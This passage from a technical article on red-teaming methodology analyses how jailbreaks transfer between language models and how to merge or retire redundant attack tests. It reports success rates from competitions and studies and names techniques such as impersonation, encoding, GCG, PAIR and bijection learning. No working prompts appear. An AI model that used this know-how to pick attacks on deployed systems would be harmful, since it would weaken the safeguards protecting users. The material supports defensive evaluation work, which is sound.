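Here $T_{st}$ is the rate from source $s$ to target $t$, and $m$ is the overall mean. The general strength of the attacks found on the source, $a_s$, is the row mean minus $m$, and the general weakness of the target, $v_t$, is the column mean minus $m$. The remainder, $e_{st}$, is specific to the pair. For P and X, the model predicts 40 + 10 + 20 = 70%, so only 4 points are specific to the pair. For R and Z, it predicts 40 − 10 − 20 = 10%, but the observed rate is 26%, 16 points higher. R and Z are therefore the pair with something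 in common, even though their rate is one of the lowest in the table.

Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so it is better to fit the statistical model to log odds. If a model is both a source and a target, the cell that pairs it with itself measures repetition and should be left out of the fit. Prompts found on a resistant model may come mostly from easy behaviours, which would make them look stronger than they are. Adding a term for each behaviour, as in the earlier model of difficulty, corrects for this.

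The target's general weakness depends partly on its safeguards. *JailBound* (2026) reports an average success rate of 20.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 for prompts optimised on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B, much lower than on several other open-weight models. Filters around Claude, its size or its safety training could each explain the gap. Alotaibi and Ahmed kept the model the same in their safeguard matrix, which shows how much of the variation safeguards alone can produce.

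*SoK* also gives an index of how concentrated an attack's success is across models. Each model's share of the attack's total success is its ASR divided by the sum of the ASRs, and the index is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if the attack works on only one model and $1/N$ if it works equally well on all $N$. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time on each of ten models therefore scores the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time on each, so readers need the ASRs as well as the index.

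### Transfer between image classifiers

Much of the theory of transfer comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker without access to the target model can make one using a surrogate, another model trained for the same task, and then send it to the target.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many independent ways of altering an image fool two models at once. They treated an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The gradient is the direction in which a small step raises the classifier's error fastest. If a step needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient step's effect to succeed, up to $1/\alpha^2$ steps at right angles to one another can succeed. For example, up to 25 can succeed when a fifth of the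 effect is enough.

For two simple networks that classified handwritten digits, an average of 44.28 such directions per image fooled the source model, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random steps within the space that these directions span fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24, so the figure of about 25 dimensions isn't a general constant.

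The same study also measured distances to the models' decision boundaries to explain why transfer is so common. In adversarial directions, an image was on average 1.64 units from the boundary where the source model changes its answer, and the two models' boundaries were only 0.32 units apart. A step of 5 units easily crosses both. Training the target on adversarial examples widened the gap to 0.63 units, which was too little to prevent transfer.

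Their counterexample is at least as important for red teaming, because it shows that two models can both be vulnerable without being vulnerable to the same attacks. They altered the digit data so that adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, even though both models were accurate and easy to attack directly.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what determines the amount of transfer. Suppose the attacker moves an image a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient. The target's error then rises by approximately

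$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, S \, R.$$

$S$ is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The third metric, $V$, is the variance of the surrogate's error at a given input when researchers retrain it on different samples of the same kind of data. If $V$ is high, the attacker may find a weak spot that exists only in that particular surrogate. The three metrics correspond closely to the parts of the matrix, with $S$ describing the target, $R$ the pair and $V$ the source.

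The experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Complex models, which fit their training data with few restrictions, were easier to attack than simpler models of the same type. Simple models generally made better surrogates for crafting adversarial examples, even with only a fifth of the training data. Gradient alignment predicted how much of a direct attack's effect remained after transfer. Attackers can reduce their dependence on one surrogate by optimising against several at once.

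### What fails to carry over to text

The formula assumes a small step, but changing even one word of text is a large step, and role play rewrites the whole prompt. The gradients are also hard to compare, because different language models split text into different tokens and represent each token with vectors of different lengths. The angle between two such gradients can't be computed directly, so neither $R$ nor the count of 25 shared dimensions has a direct equivalent for most pairs of language models. The advice to choose a simple surrogate is doubtful too, since a small language model may be unable to read an encoded request.

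Researchers have therefore looked for other explanations. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later finding from vision that different models learn similar "non-robust features", which are patterns that help with classification but break under small changes. For text, it looks for predictors of transfer in the models' activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) contrasts attacks made in a model's input data, which can transfer, with attacks made in its internal representations, which do not. Prompts are in the first group, but the steering directions used to compare attacks inside one model are in the second, so there is no reason to expect those directions to work on another model without a way to align the two models' activations.

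### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (also released as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), replaced gradient alignment with a measure that works across language models. They tested each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, on 10,329 prompts made by applying 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests.

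Their analysis has four steps:

1. Draw ten responses to each prompt from each model and score them from 0 to 1. The average is the prompt's strength on that model, and the highest score is its success.
2. Give every model 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, find the 100 others with the most similar activations.
3. Calculate the similarity of two models as the overlap between their lists of neighbours, from 0 to 1.
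4. Measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts success on the target, defined as a best score of at least 0.5.

Step 4 measures transfer with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was strong between some dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

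One experiment tested whether similarity causes transfer by training three "student" models, each to imitate a "teacher" from another model family. The training data combined the teacher's answers to harmless instructions with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, whether they came from the fixed set of prompts or were newly optimised against the student.

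This is better evidence than the correlation, but training a student on a teacher's answers changes more than the student's neighbour lists, so similarity may not be the only cause. As a measure of transfer, AUROC reflects only how prompts are ranked, so it can be high even when hardly any of them succeed on the target. Some attacks are also strong on almost every model, which raises the AUROC even for unrelated pairs. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, which hides any asymmetry. They also chose the layer for comparing activations because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship between similarity and transfer would probably be weaker on new models.

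Even models built in the same way can have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with one billion parameters each. The models came from 25 collections of pretraining text, from which a model first learns language. Each collection was used in three pretraining runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of the data. The researchers then put each pretrained model through two separate runs of the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. They drew 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and correlated the rates at which each pair of models failed to refuse.

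| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Success on the other model, relative to the first model's own | Best of 91 templates stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 | 67% of pairs |
| The same text, different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 0.931 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 | |

The correlations are corrected for sampling noise. The middle column covers the tenth of prompts that worked best on the first model. Chang and colleagues used half of that model's responses to select these prompts and the other half to score the model, so that lucky successes don't make transfer look worse.

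A new pretraining run therefore changes which prompts work much more than new text does, although the choice of text strongly affects how often a model breaks overall. The figures of 93% and 27% can both be true if several templates nearly tie for first place, so that a small change reorders them. Most of the correlation of 0.811 may come from templates that work on everything. When Chang and colleagues subtracted each template's strength and each request's difficulty, the gap in correlation between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only the text rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

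These models are tiny by current standards, and the main judge checked whether a model refused, not whether it gave a useful harmful answer. Human labels on four of the models gave a similar gap of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the judge on the same responses. The pattern also held at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a commercial model, where each extra pretraining run would be very expensive.

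### Two public competitions

The largest transfer tests on commercial models come from public competitions. In the 2025 competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models acting as agents, which can use tools as well as write text. After a stricter judge had screened the successful attacks, the organisers selected 4,700, with up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, and replayed them on 19 models.

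Attacks that worked on the more robust models also worked on many others, and the less robust models were vulnerable to attacks from almost every source. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, most models reached nearly 100%. One template that needed almost no changes worked for 58%, 50% and 45% of behaviours on three Gemini models, and for 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

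Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and behaviour in the 2026 competition on prompt injection. They replayed each of the 2,679 attacks once on every target that could accept it, including the model it came from and two models that were not in the competition.

| Target | Share of saved attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
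| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (not in the competition) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These rates depend on the mix of attacks, most of which came from the less robust models. They also include repeats of attacks on the model they were found on. For Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% is about 67 successes. At least 22 of those were repeats, because at least half of the 44 attacks found on it worked again. Attacks found on other models therefore succeeded against it at most 1.7% of the time.

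The rest of the matrix is equally lopsided. Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12–69% of the time on other models. Those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other target except Claude Opus 4.5, where they succeeded only 1–5% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. The asymmetry alone can't establish this, because it would also appear if attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance. An attack strong enough for the most resistant model would then break all the others, and attacks from weak models would rarely work on strong ones.

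Selection and shared habits could produce much of the same pattern. Participants could try a method on one model and adapt it for another, so some attacks credited to Claude Opus 4.5 may have been first developed on weaker models, where they would still work. Participants also broke Claude Opus 4.5 on only about a third of behaviours, probably the easier ones. The organisers replayed only successful attacks, so the results can't show how often a prompt that failed on one model would have worked on another. With only 44 attacks, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

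Dziemian and colleagues looked for near-duplicates by converting successful attacks into numerical vectors that reflect their meaning. They linked any two attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.8 and treated each connected group as a cluster. The largest cluster contained 63 submissions that worked on 21 of 41 behaviours and 9 models. All 63 presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, and their average similarity was 0.92.

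One participant contributed all 63 submissions in this cluster. Three of the other four clusters also came from one person each, while nine people contributed to the fifth. In a count of distinct attacks, the 63 submissions are closer to one finding than to 63. They also show that one idea can work on many models. The template worked on nine, which is a lower limit because the participant may not have tried it on the rest.

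### Predicting a new model's weakness from its neighbours

If similar models have similar weaknesses, a tester could estimate a new model's ASR from older results. Helm, Liu and Yang tried this on 79 models in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026). They sent the same few attack prompts to every model and converted the responses into vectors, which placed models with similar responses near one another. They then estimated a new model's ASR by combining the known ASRs of its neighbours with its own ASR on the few prompts.

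In each of 200 random splits, they trained the method on 50 models and tested it on the other 29. With five prompts, it predicted a model's attack success rate on the full set of 2,622 better than the average for models from the same developer did. They also used average precision to measure how well each method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models. Random guessing would score about 0.25, while the combined method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with fifty.

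The neighbours help only when the tester can send very few prompts. With fifty prompts, the method gave 84% of the weight to the new model's own results, and adding the neighbours reduced the average error by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with those results alone. With ten or more prompts, a standard statistical model with one term for each system's resistance and one for each prompt's difficulty also did better than the neighbours alone.

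The method predicts an overall success rate. It can help a team decide which of 50 models to test first, but it doesn't show which attacks will work or whether they overlap, so it can't replace an outcome table.

### When one model's results can stand in for another's

Replaying saved prompts can prove that a new model is vulnerable, but a failed replay is much weaker evidence that the model is robust, because the same attack might succeed if adapted to the new model. The developer may also have trained on the saved prompts. After the 2026 competition, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, so a successor's resistance might not extend far beyond those prompts.

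The attack success rate fell from 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks selected for success on the older model make up at most 14% of the saved set (nine for each of 41 behaviours), so they can't account for the whole 29-point difference. Gemini 3 Pro does resist the old attacks better, but a new run would be needed to measure how well it resists attacks designed for it.

| Change to the target | What the old results still support | What to run |
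|---|---|---|
| None, apart from a new date | Rates and overlaps, if the version is truly the same | A small sample, to detect silent updates |
| The same pretrained model and safety data, trained in a different order | Most prompt-level results | A sample from every family |
| The same pretrained model with new safety data | Ideas about which attacks to try | The full suite |
| A new pretraining run | A rough ranking of prompts, but not the best attack | The full suite |
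| New standing instructions, filters or reasoning settings | Little about success rates | The full suite against the complete system |

The second row rests on Chang and colleagues' results from small models. They changed only the order of the safety examples, so the row doesn't cover a developer who changes the examples themselves. The last row is strict even about a change of instructions because Helm and colleagues tested one small Gemma model with 100 different sets of standing instructions, and its ASR ranged from 22% to 80%.

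Overlap needs the same caution as success rates because it can also change from one model to another. Suppose another developer has trained a third model to refuse thousands of copies of A, a popular prompt, but has never come across B. On this model, A breaks 6 behaviours, B breaks 30, and they share 5. Phi falls from 0.88 to 0.29, and B's marginal gain after A rises from 2 points to 25. A made B nearly redundant on the first model only because A worked there.

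Small changes in attack strength can have the same effect. If a new pretraining run usually changes which template is best, it can also change which attacks make others redundant, as the guard model did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. A fair test of whether B is redundant given A must therefore include some targets on which A fails.

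## Merging duplicate tests and retiring old ones

Running every attack on several targets takes a lot of compute, so a team with hundreds of variants can look for likely duplicates by comparing labels, wording or techniques before it compares outcomes.

| Basis | What goes in | How groups form | What the team must choose | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A description of each variant, and a taxonomy | A person or a model assigns each variant to a family | How fine the categories are | Merges variants of one family that break different behaviours |
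| Text | The prompts | Software measures similarity and clusters the prompts | A similarity threshold | Misses rewordings of one idea |
| Components | A list of the techniques in each variant | Variants with enough techniques in common go together | The share that must match | Gives a technique that does nothing the same weight as one that works |
| Outcomes | The outcome table, with repeat runs | Variants go together if their phi is close to rerun agreement | How close it must be | Merges different ideas that break the same easy behaviours |

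### Labels from a taxonomy

The taxonomy in *Guarding the Guardrails* grew out of a red-teaming challenge at Sapienza University of Rome, where 48 students had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. The researchers combined categories from earlier papers with patterns in the students' dialogues to form seven families, each divided into techniques. They then labelled each of the 1,364 dialogues by hand with every technique it contained.

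| Family | Dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict: instructions that compete with the refusal training | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload: a complicated task that distracts from the request | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning: false premises or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
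| Privilege escalation: a claim of special access | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

Impersonation appears in 51% of dialogues, making it seven times as common as privilege escalation. These counts reflect which attacks students chose to try, and their choices had little to do with which attacks worked best. Data poisoning had the highest success rate of the seven families but appeared in fewer than a third as many dialogues as impersonation.

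The family counts add up to 2,296 because most dialogues have several labels. A dialogue that gives the model a character and also tells it to ignore its rules belongs to two families. If a team merged every pair of tests that share a label, such dialogues would combine the two largest families into one group.

The groups also depend on the taxonomy. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared 44 earlier schemes for classifying prompt injections and jailbreaks, with 1,488 categories in total. No two schemes divided the methods of building a prompt in the same way, and 709 of the categories described something else, such as the attacker's goal. For example, by the definitions in *Guarding the Guardrails*, PAIR's role-play template is impersonation, and its templates that appeal to logic and authority are persuasion. A scheme based on how attackers find their prompts would put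 all three together.

Language models can assign labels, but the quality varies. GPT-5, with the taxonomy in its instructions, found on average 26% of the families and 20% of the techniques that the Sapienza researchers had marked in 91 successful dialogues. It had the hard task of naming the techniques likely to make the model comply on the next turn. Damianakis and Psounis had a model choose from a fixed list and quote the words that justified each label. On 300 prompts, its labels matched the first author's with a score of 0.97 for broad classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is a perfect match. One class appears in 99% of their main set of prompts, which makes a high score for broad classes easier to reach. The quotations are useful because they let a second person check each label quickly.

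### Similar wording

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write thousands of attack prompts for each of 14 safety policies. To keep small edits to a successful prompt from inflating the count of successes, they counted a prompt as new only if its similarity to every earlier success was below one third. They measured similarity by the short sequences that two prompts share, and chose the threshold by inspecting examples.

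The topic count came from converting the prompts into vectors that represent their meaning and grouping those within a distance of 0.3. A much larger distance would put all the prompts in one group, and a much smaller one would leave each prompt on its own. The number of topics changed with the distance, but the more varied of two sets of prompts had more topics at every distance tested. Comparisons between suites are therefore more reliable than a claim that a suite contains a particular number of distinct attacks.

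These vectors mix the subject of a request with the technique around it, so one fictional frame applied to 20 subjects can look like 20 different tests. To address this, *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) groups jailbreaks by the difference between the vector for the full prompt and the vector for the plain request.

Damianakis and Psounis removed the requests from 4,663 prompt templates, instructed an embedding model to represent how each template was built, and sorted the templates into 33 clusters. The clusters' agreement with the technique labels was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 without the instruction. Grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40.

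The clusters grouped duplicates well within a single benchmark, where two templates with the same techniques shared a cluster 98% of the time. But templates with different techniques also shared a cluster 39% of the time, so merging by cluster would combine many distinct tests. Across benchmarks, templates with identical techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, far below the 15% for random pairs, because each benchmark has its own style of wording. A team that relied on these clusters to merge tests from several sources would miss nearly all the duplicates between them.

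### The price of variety

Removing near-duplicates can lower a suite's average success rate, because the most common prompts are often the ones that work. Hu and colleagues measured this trade-off by scoring their system on coverage and diversity as well as success. They defined coverage as the number of policies on which more than 10% of prompts succeed, and diversity as the average number of topics in up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. They trained the attacking model on its own results against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 examples per policy, and varied how they picked the successful prompts.

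| Training of the attacking model | Policies covered, of 14 | Average ASR | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21.1% | 196 |
| 2,000 successes, with no duplicates removed | 13 | 56.2% | 182 |
| 2,000 left after removing near-duplicates from 3,000 | 13 | 54.9% | 216 |
| 2,000 left after removing near-duplicates from 5,000 | 12 | 52.5% | 346 |

Training on unfiltered successes more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) but slightly reduced variety. To remove near-duplicates, Hu and colleagues repeatedly found the two most similar prompts and deleted one. When they started from 5,000 prompts, this nearly doubled the number of topics, but it lowered ASR by 3.7 percentage points and reduced the number of policies covered by one. A team that chose by ASR alone would pick the least varied version in the table. Even with more topics, the prompts for all 346 could still depend on a few techniques.

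### Shared components

Describing each test by the techniques it uses avoids forcing it into a single family. Damianakis and Psounis list 34 techniques in six classes: manipulating the instruction, faking its source, obscuring the text, giving a reason to comply, changing the situation, and constraining the response. The median template in their main set combines three techniques from two classes. The 4,663 templates have 631 combinations of labels, so merging only those with identical labels would produce groups of about seven templates on average.

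A looser rule needs a threshold, such as a minimum Jaccard overlap between two lists of techniques or classes. Very common components distort this measure. Suppose one template combines a direct command with a fake system message, and another combines a direct command with an appeal to authority. They share one of three classes, an overlap of 0.33, but the shared class appears in 99% of templates, so sharing it is almost no evidence that the two are alike. Leaving out such components is a simple improvement, and with estimates of how much each component contributes to success, the measure could weight components more precisely.

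A list of components also doesn't show which one makes the model comply. Two variants can share a character and a ban on refusing but differ in the one sentence that has that effect. Removing one component at a time and rerunning the variant tests this directly.

*WildFakeToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, uses a stricter rule to merge ways of altering images. Two methods count as duplicates only if a programmer would write essentially the same tool for both. Adding film grain and adding sensor noise stay separate, although they share a general theme. This caution suits red teaming too, because wrongly merging two attacks can hide a weakness, which is worse than wasting some computing time on an unnoticed duplicate.

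### The same outcomes

Comparing outcomes comes closest to showing what a team wants to know, but it can make unrelated attacks look alike when some behaviours are easy to elicit. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG, which appends gibberish to a request, and PAIR, which rewrites it, each succeeded on 17 of 50 requests on Vicuna-7B, according to the language-model judge. Twelve of the requests succeeded without modification. If both attacks succeeded on those 12 and their other five successes fell at random among the remaining 38 requests, the phi coefficient between their outcomes would be about 0.6.

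A team can guard against this by excluding behaviours that the unmodified request elicits in the same number of attempts. Here, that would leave each attack with only five successes, too few to measure overlap, so the team would also need to add behaviours, preferably ones that are harder to elicit.

### How much the settings of one attack differ

Merging by label would keep one variant of each attack, usually the most successful, and could lose coverage. Maple and colleagues found that using all three PAIR templates instead of the best one added 19 points of union coverage on Mistral-7B and 18 on Qwen3-0.6B. They also tested 36 settings of bijection learning, which uses worked examples to teach the model a substitution alphabet and then sends the request in it. The settings combined six levels of letter replacement with six numbers of examples.

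| Target | Best single setting | All 36 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% |

Some of these gains come from extra attempts. The best PAIR template had up to three attempts at each behaviour, and the three templates together had up to nine. For bijection learning, the limits were 1 and 36. Without repeat runs, the study can't separate this effect from real complementarity. The problem is common. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that using the same datasets and judges doesn't equalise the number of calls to the target.

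The published PAIR results allow a fairer comparison between one round with each of the three templates and three rounds with one template, because both use three attempts.

| Use of three attempts | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| One round with each template | 48% | 66% |
| Three rounds of role play | 53% | 61% |
| Three rounds of logical appeal | 55% | 64% |
| Three rounds of appeal to authority | 69% | 75% |

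With the same number of attempts, sticking with the best template worked better than trying all three. Later rounds build on the target's replies, so they aren't simple repeats, but the result suggests that variety may not be the best use of three attempts.

The one-round results also show how the templates' successes relate. If the outcomes were unrelated, the three templates would together break

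$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$$

of the behaviours, which is 49% on Mistral and 68% on Qwen. The observed figures are 48% and 66%. Templates that filled one another's gaps would have done better than this. The close match could come from pure luck on each attempt, or from templates that reliably break unrelated sets of behaviours, and only reruns could tell these apart.

Bijection learning gives better evidence of a real difference, at least on Llama-3.1-8B. All its successes came from settings that replaced either no letters or eight, with six settings at each level. The six that replaced no letters together broke 31% of behaviours, well below the 49% expected if their successes were unrelated. The six that replaced eight letters broke 16%, compared with an expected 30%. Changing the number of examples therefore mostly repeated the same successes. But the two levels had only 4 behaviours in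 common, about the 5 expected by chance. Luck alone doesn't explain why successes overlapped heavily within each level but no more than expected between them. A team could reasonably merge settings that differ only in the number of examples and keep the two levels separate, though with so few successes it should repeat the runs first.

In the same results, the most successful setting on all three models left all 26 letters unchanged, so labeling it an encoding attack is inaccurate. The study does not report a success rate for unmodified requests, so it is impossible to tell how much the attack contributed to the 81% success rate on Mistral.

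### What software engineers lost by cutting tests

Software teams have long faced the same choice with the tests they rerun whenever a program changes. Test-suite reduction removes tests that seem redundant, for example because other tests run the same lines of code. One early study found that this barely affected fault detection. Rothermel and colleagues then compared suites of various sizes for several programs and found that reduction could severely compromise it. Two tests can run the same lines with different inputs, and only one of the inputs may trigger a fault.

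Much of the early research relied on artificial faults planted in a program. Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) instead used real test failures from 1,478 failed builds in 32 open-source projects, and checked whether a suite reduced at one point would have caught the failures that came later. The reduced suites were less effective than the usual measures suggested, and those measures did not predict how well a reduced suite would work later.

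*Scalable Similarity-Aware Test Suite Minimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that keeps every test needed to detect all the known faults, but cautions that this doesn't guarantee the detection of unknown ones. In red teaming, the known faults are the behaviours for which an attack in the suite succeeds on the current model. A smaller suite that preserves union coverage exactly on that model may still do much worse than the full suite on the next one.

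A team can safely cut more tests from a more redundant suite. *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (2025) applied several reduction methods to suites with different levels of redundancy, and all of the methods generally found more faults when the original suite was more redundant. Some suites needed at least 30% of their tests to cover every requirement. A fixed target, such as halving every suite, therefore makes little sense. In a red-teaming suite, keeping at least one test from every attack family is roughly equivalent to covering every requirement.

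A red team with old results can repeat Shi and colleagues' experiment. It would choose which attacks to drop using only the results from its oldest target, then count the behaviours that the smaller suite would have missed on each later target. This requires no new attack runs if the full suite ran on every target.

### Deciding what to do with a duplicate

1. Retire a test that no longer measures anything, for example because it needs a feature that no current target has. Archive its prompts and results.
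2. Merge two tests if a programmer would write essentially the same code for both.
3. For each remaining test, compare its marginal gain with the gain expected from rerunning a test already in the suite. If it clearly adds more, keep it at full weight.
4. If it doesn't, check the overlap on other targets, including some on which the overlapping test fails. If the overlap disappears there, or the team has no such results, keep one representative for routine runs. Run the other test less often, such as on each new model version and after each change to the safeguards.
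5. If the overlap holds on those targets too, the next step depends on cost. Keep a cheap test but lower its weight in averages. Retire an expensive one, unless it is the only check on an old repair.

Lowering the weight of duplicate attacks matters only for averages. In the running example, the mean ASR of the four attacks is 31%. If A and B each get half weight, so that together they count as one attack, the mean falls to 28%. Union coverage needs no correction because it counts each behaviour once.

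The most important reason to keep a redundant test is that an attack that now fails may be the only evidence that an old repair still holds. Hu and colleagues trained a target to refuse the successful prompts from their untrained attacking model, had the attacking model write new ones, and repeated the process. The attack's average success rate fell from 21.1% to 17.5% after one round of repair and to 13.7% after two, which is still about two thirds of the original rate. A suite should therefore keep the saved prompts to check that the repair holds, and rerun the attack from its first step to check that the repair extends to new prompts.

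A redundant test is also worth keeping in case the target changes. Damianakis and Psounis compared templates from published benchmarks with 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defences. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition's. Only about 2% of submissions to this and another competition succeeded, so these figures measure how often attackers tried obfuscation, not how often it worked. Even so, a team that dropped its obfuscation attacks because they added little on an undefended model would be unprepared for much of what people try against a defended one.

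Differences in compute can settle the remaining cases. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception needed one response per request, while GCG ran 250 optimisation steps with 512 candidates in each, or 128,000 in total. Removing a redundant template like DeepInception saves almost no compute, so keeping it needs less justification than keeping a search like GCG.

### The decision for A and B

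In the running example, dropping B loses 2 behaviours and dropping A loses 4, so A is the better representative if both take the same resources to run. The two attacks use different prompts, so the team shouldn't merge them into one test.

B adds less than another run of A would, so there is little reason to include it in routine runs on this model. But it added 25 points on the model trained to refuse A. The team should therefore run A routinely and add B for each new model version and after any fix aimed at A.

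For routine runs, the team could compromise by trying B only on the 58 behaviours that A fails to break. This should find the same 2 extra behaviours with 42 fewer runs. When the next model arrives, the team would still need to run B on all 100 behaviours to measure overlap.

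## Counting distinct jailbreaks and pricing the search for one

The team that decided to run A routinely and save B for new models still has to report how much evidence its four attacks provide. It can use the effective number, which is the number of fully distinct attacks that would provide as much evidence as the overlapping set. This is more accurate than counting four attacks, which overstates the evidence, or three, which treats A and B as the same. FAR.AI also uses the effective number to estimate what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, but it is much less suitable for that purpose.

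### The effective number

Give each attack $i$ a weight $w_i$, and each pair of attacks a similarity $\rho_{ik}$, which is 0 for attacks with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. The effective number is the squared sum of the weights, divided by the weighted sum of all pairwise similarities, including each attack's similarity of 1 with itself:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\sum_k w_i w_k\,\rho_{ik}}.$$

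Survey statisticians use a version of this formula, Kish's effective sample size, for samples whose members resemble one another. If measurements all have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlations $\rho_{ik}$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. An average of $N$ independent measurements has variance $\sigma^2/N$, so the correlated measurements are as informative as $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones.

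In the running example, each attack has a weight of 1, so the numerator is 4² = 16. The six Jaccard overlaps (0.86, 0.14, 0.24, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.34) add up to 1.98. The denominator includes each pair twice and each attack once with itself, so it is 2 × 1.98 + 4, or about 8. The four attacks therefore count as 2.0 distinct attacks. The other three also count as 2.0 without B, so B adds nothing by this measure.

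The result depends on the choice of similarity measure.

| Similarity measure | Value for A and B | Effective number of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weaker attack's successes that the stronger one also achieves | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| Phi corrected for rerun agreement, capped at 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Phi | 0.88 | 2.3 |
| Same family label (1) or different label (0) | 1 | 2.7 |

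The third row assumes a rerun agreement of 0.86 for A and B and 0.6 for C and D. Phi fits the derivation best because it is a correlation, although the four attacks don't have exactly equal variances. Jaccard overlap treats two attacks as fully distinct only if they never succeed on the same behaviour. Two unrelated attacks that each succeed 90% of the time would overlap so much by chance that they would count as only 1.1 attacks. An effective number is hard to interpret unless the team names the measure used to calculate it.

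For $M$ equally weighted attacks with an average pairwise similarity of $\bar\rho$, the formula simplifies to

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\bar\rho},$$

which can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$. With an average similarity of 0.2, ten attacks count as 3.6 and a thousand count as 5.0. In a large suite, the effective number is therefore almost entirely a statement about average similarity.

The effective number can also fall when a team adds attacks. Two unrelated attacks count as 2, but if the team adds eight copies of the first, the ten attacks count as 1.2. The second attack still exposes a separate weakness, but it now has only a tenth of the weight. The team can bring the effective number back to 2 by dividing one unit of weight among the nine identical attacks, but only if it already knows which attacks are copies.

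### How FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks

The *AI Security Leaderboard* study of July 2026 applies the effective number to a very large search. Timm and colleagues collected 67 components, of which 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request. The rest are 21 additions, such as a persona or a claim of authority, 17 ways of transforming text or turning it into other media, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. The resulting attacks are all static, because adaptive searches such as GCG would cost too much to run on so many variants.

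The researchers built two pools of variants, both spread roughly evenly across the core strategies. For the first, a program picked the other components at random until it had 1,000 variants. For the second, one experienced red-teamer specified 500 by hand, using components that tend to work in practice.

The test set has 360 requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technically specific requests that outside experts reviewed. The other half are less technical but plainly harmful.

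Running 1,500 variants on 360 requests against four models would take 2.16 million attempts. The study instead screened each combination of variant, model and domain separately, in stages.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54, or 75% |

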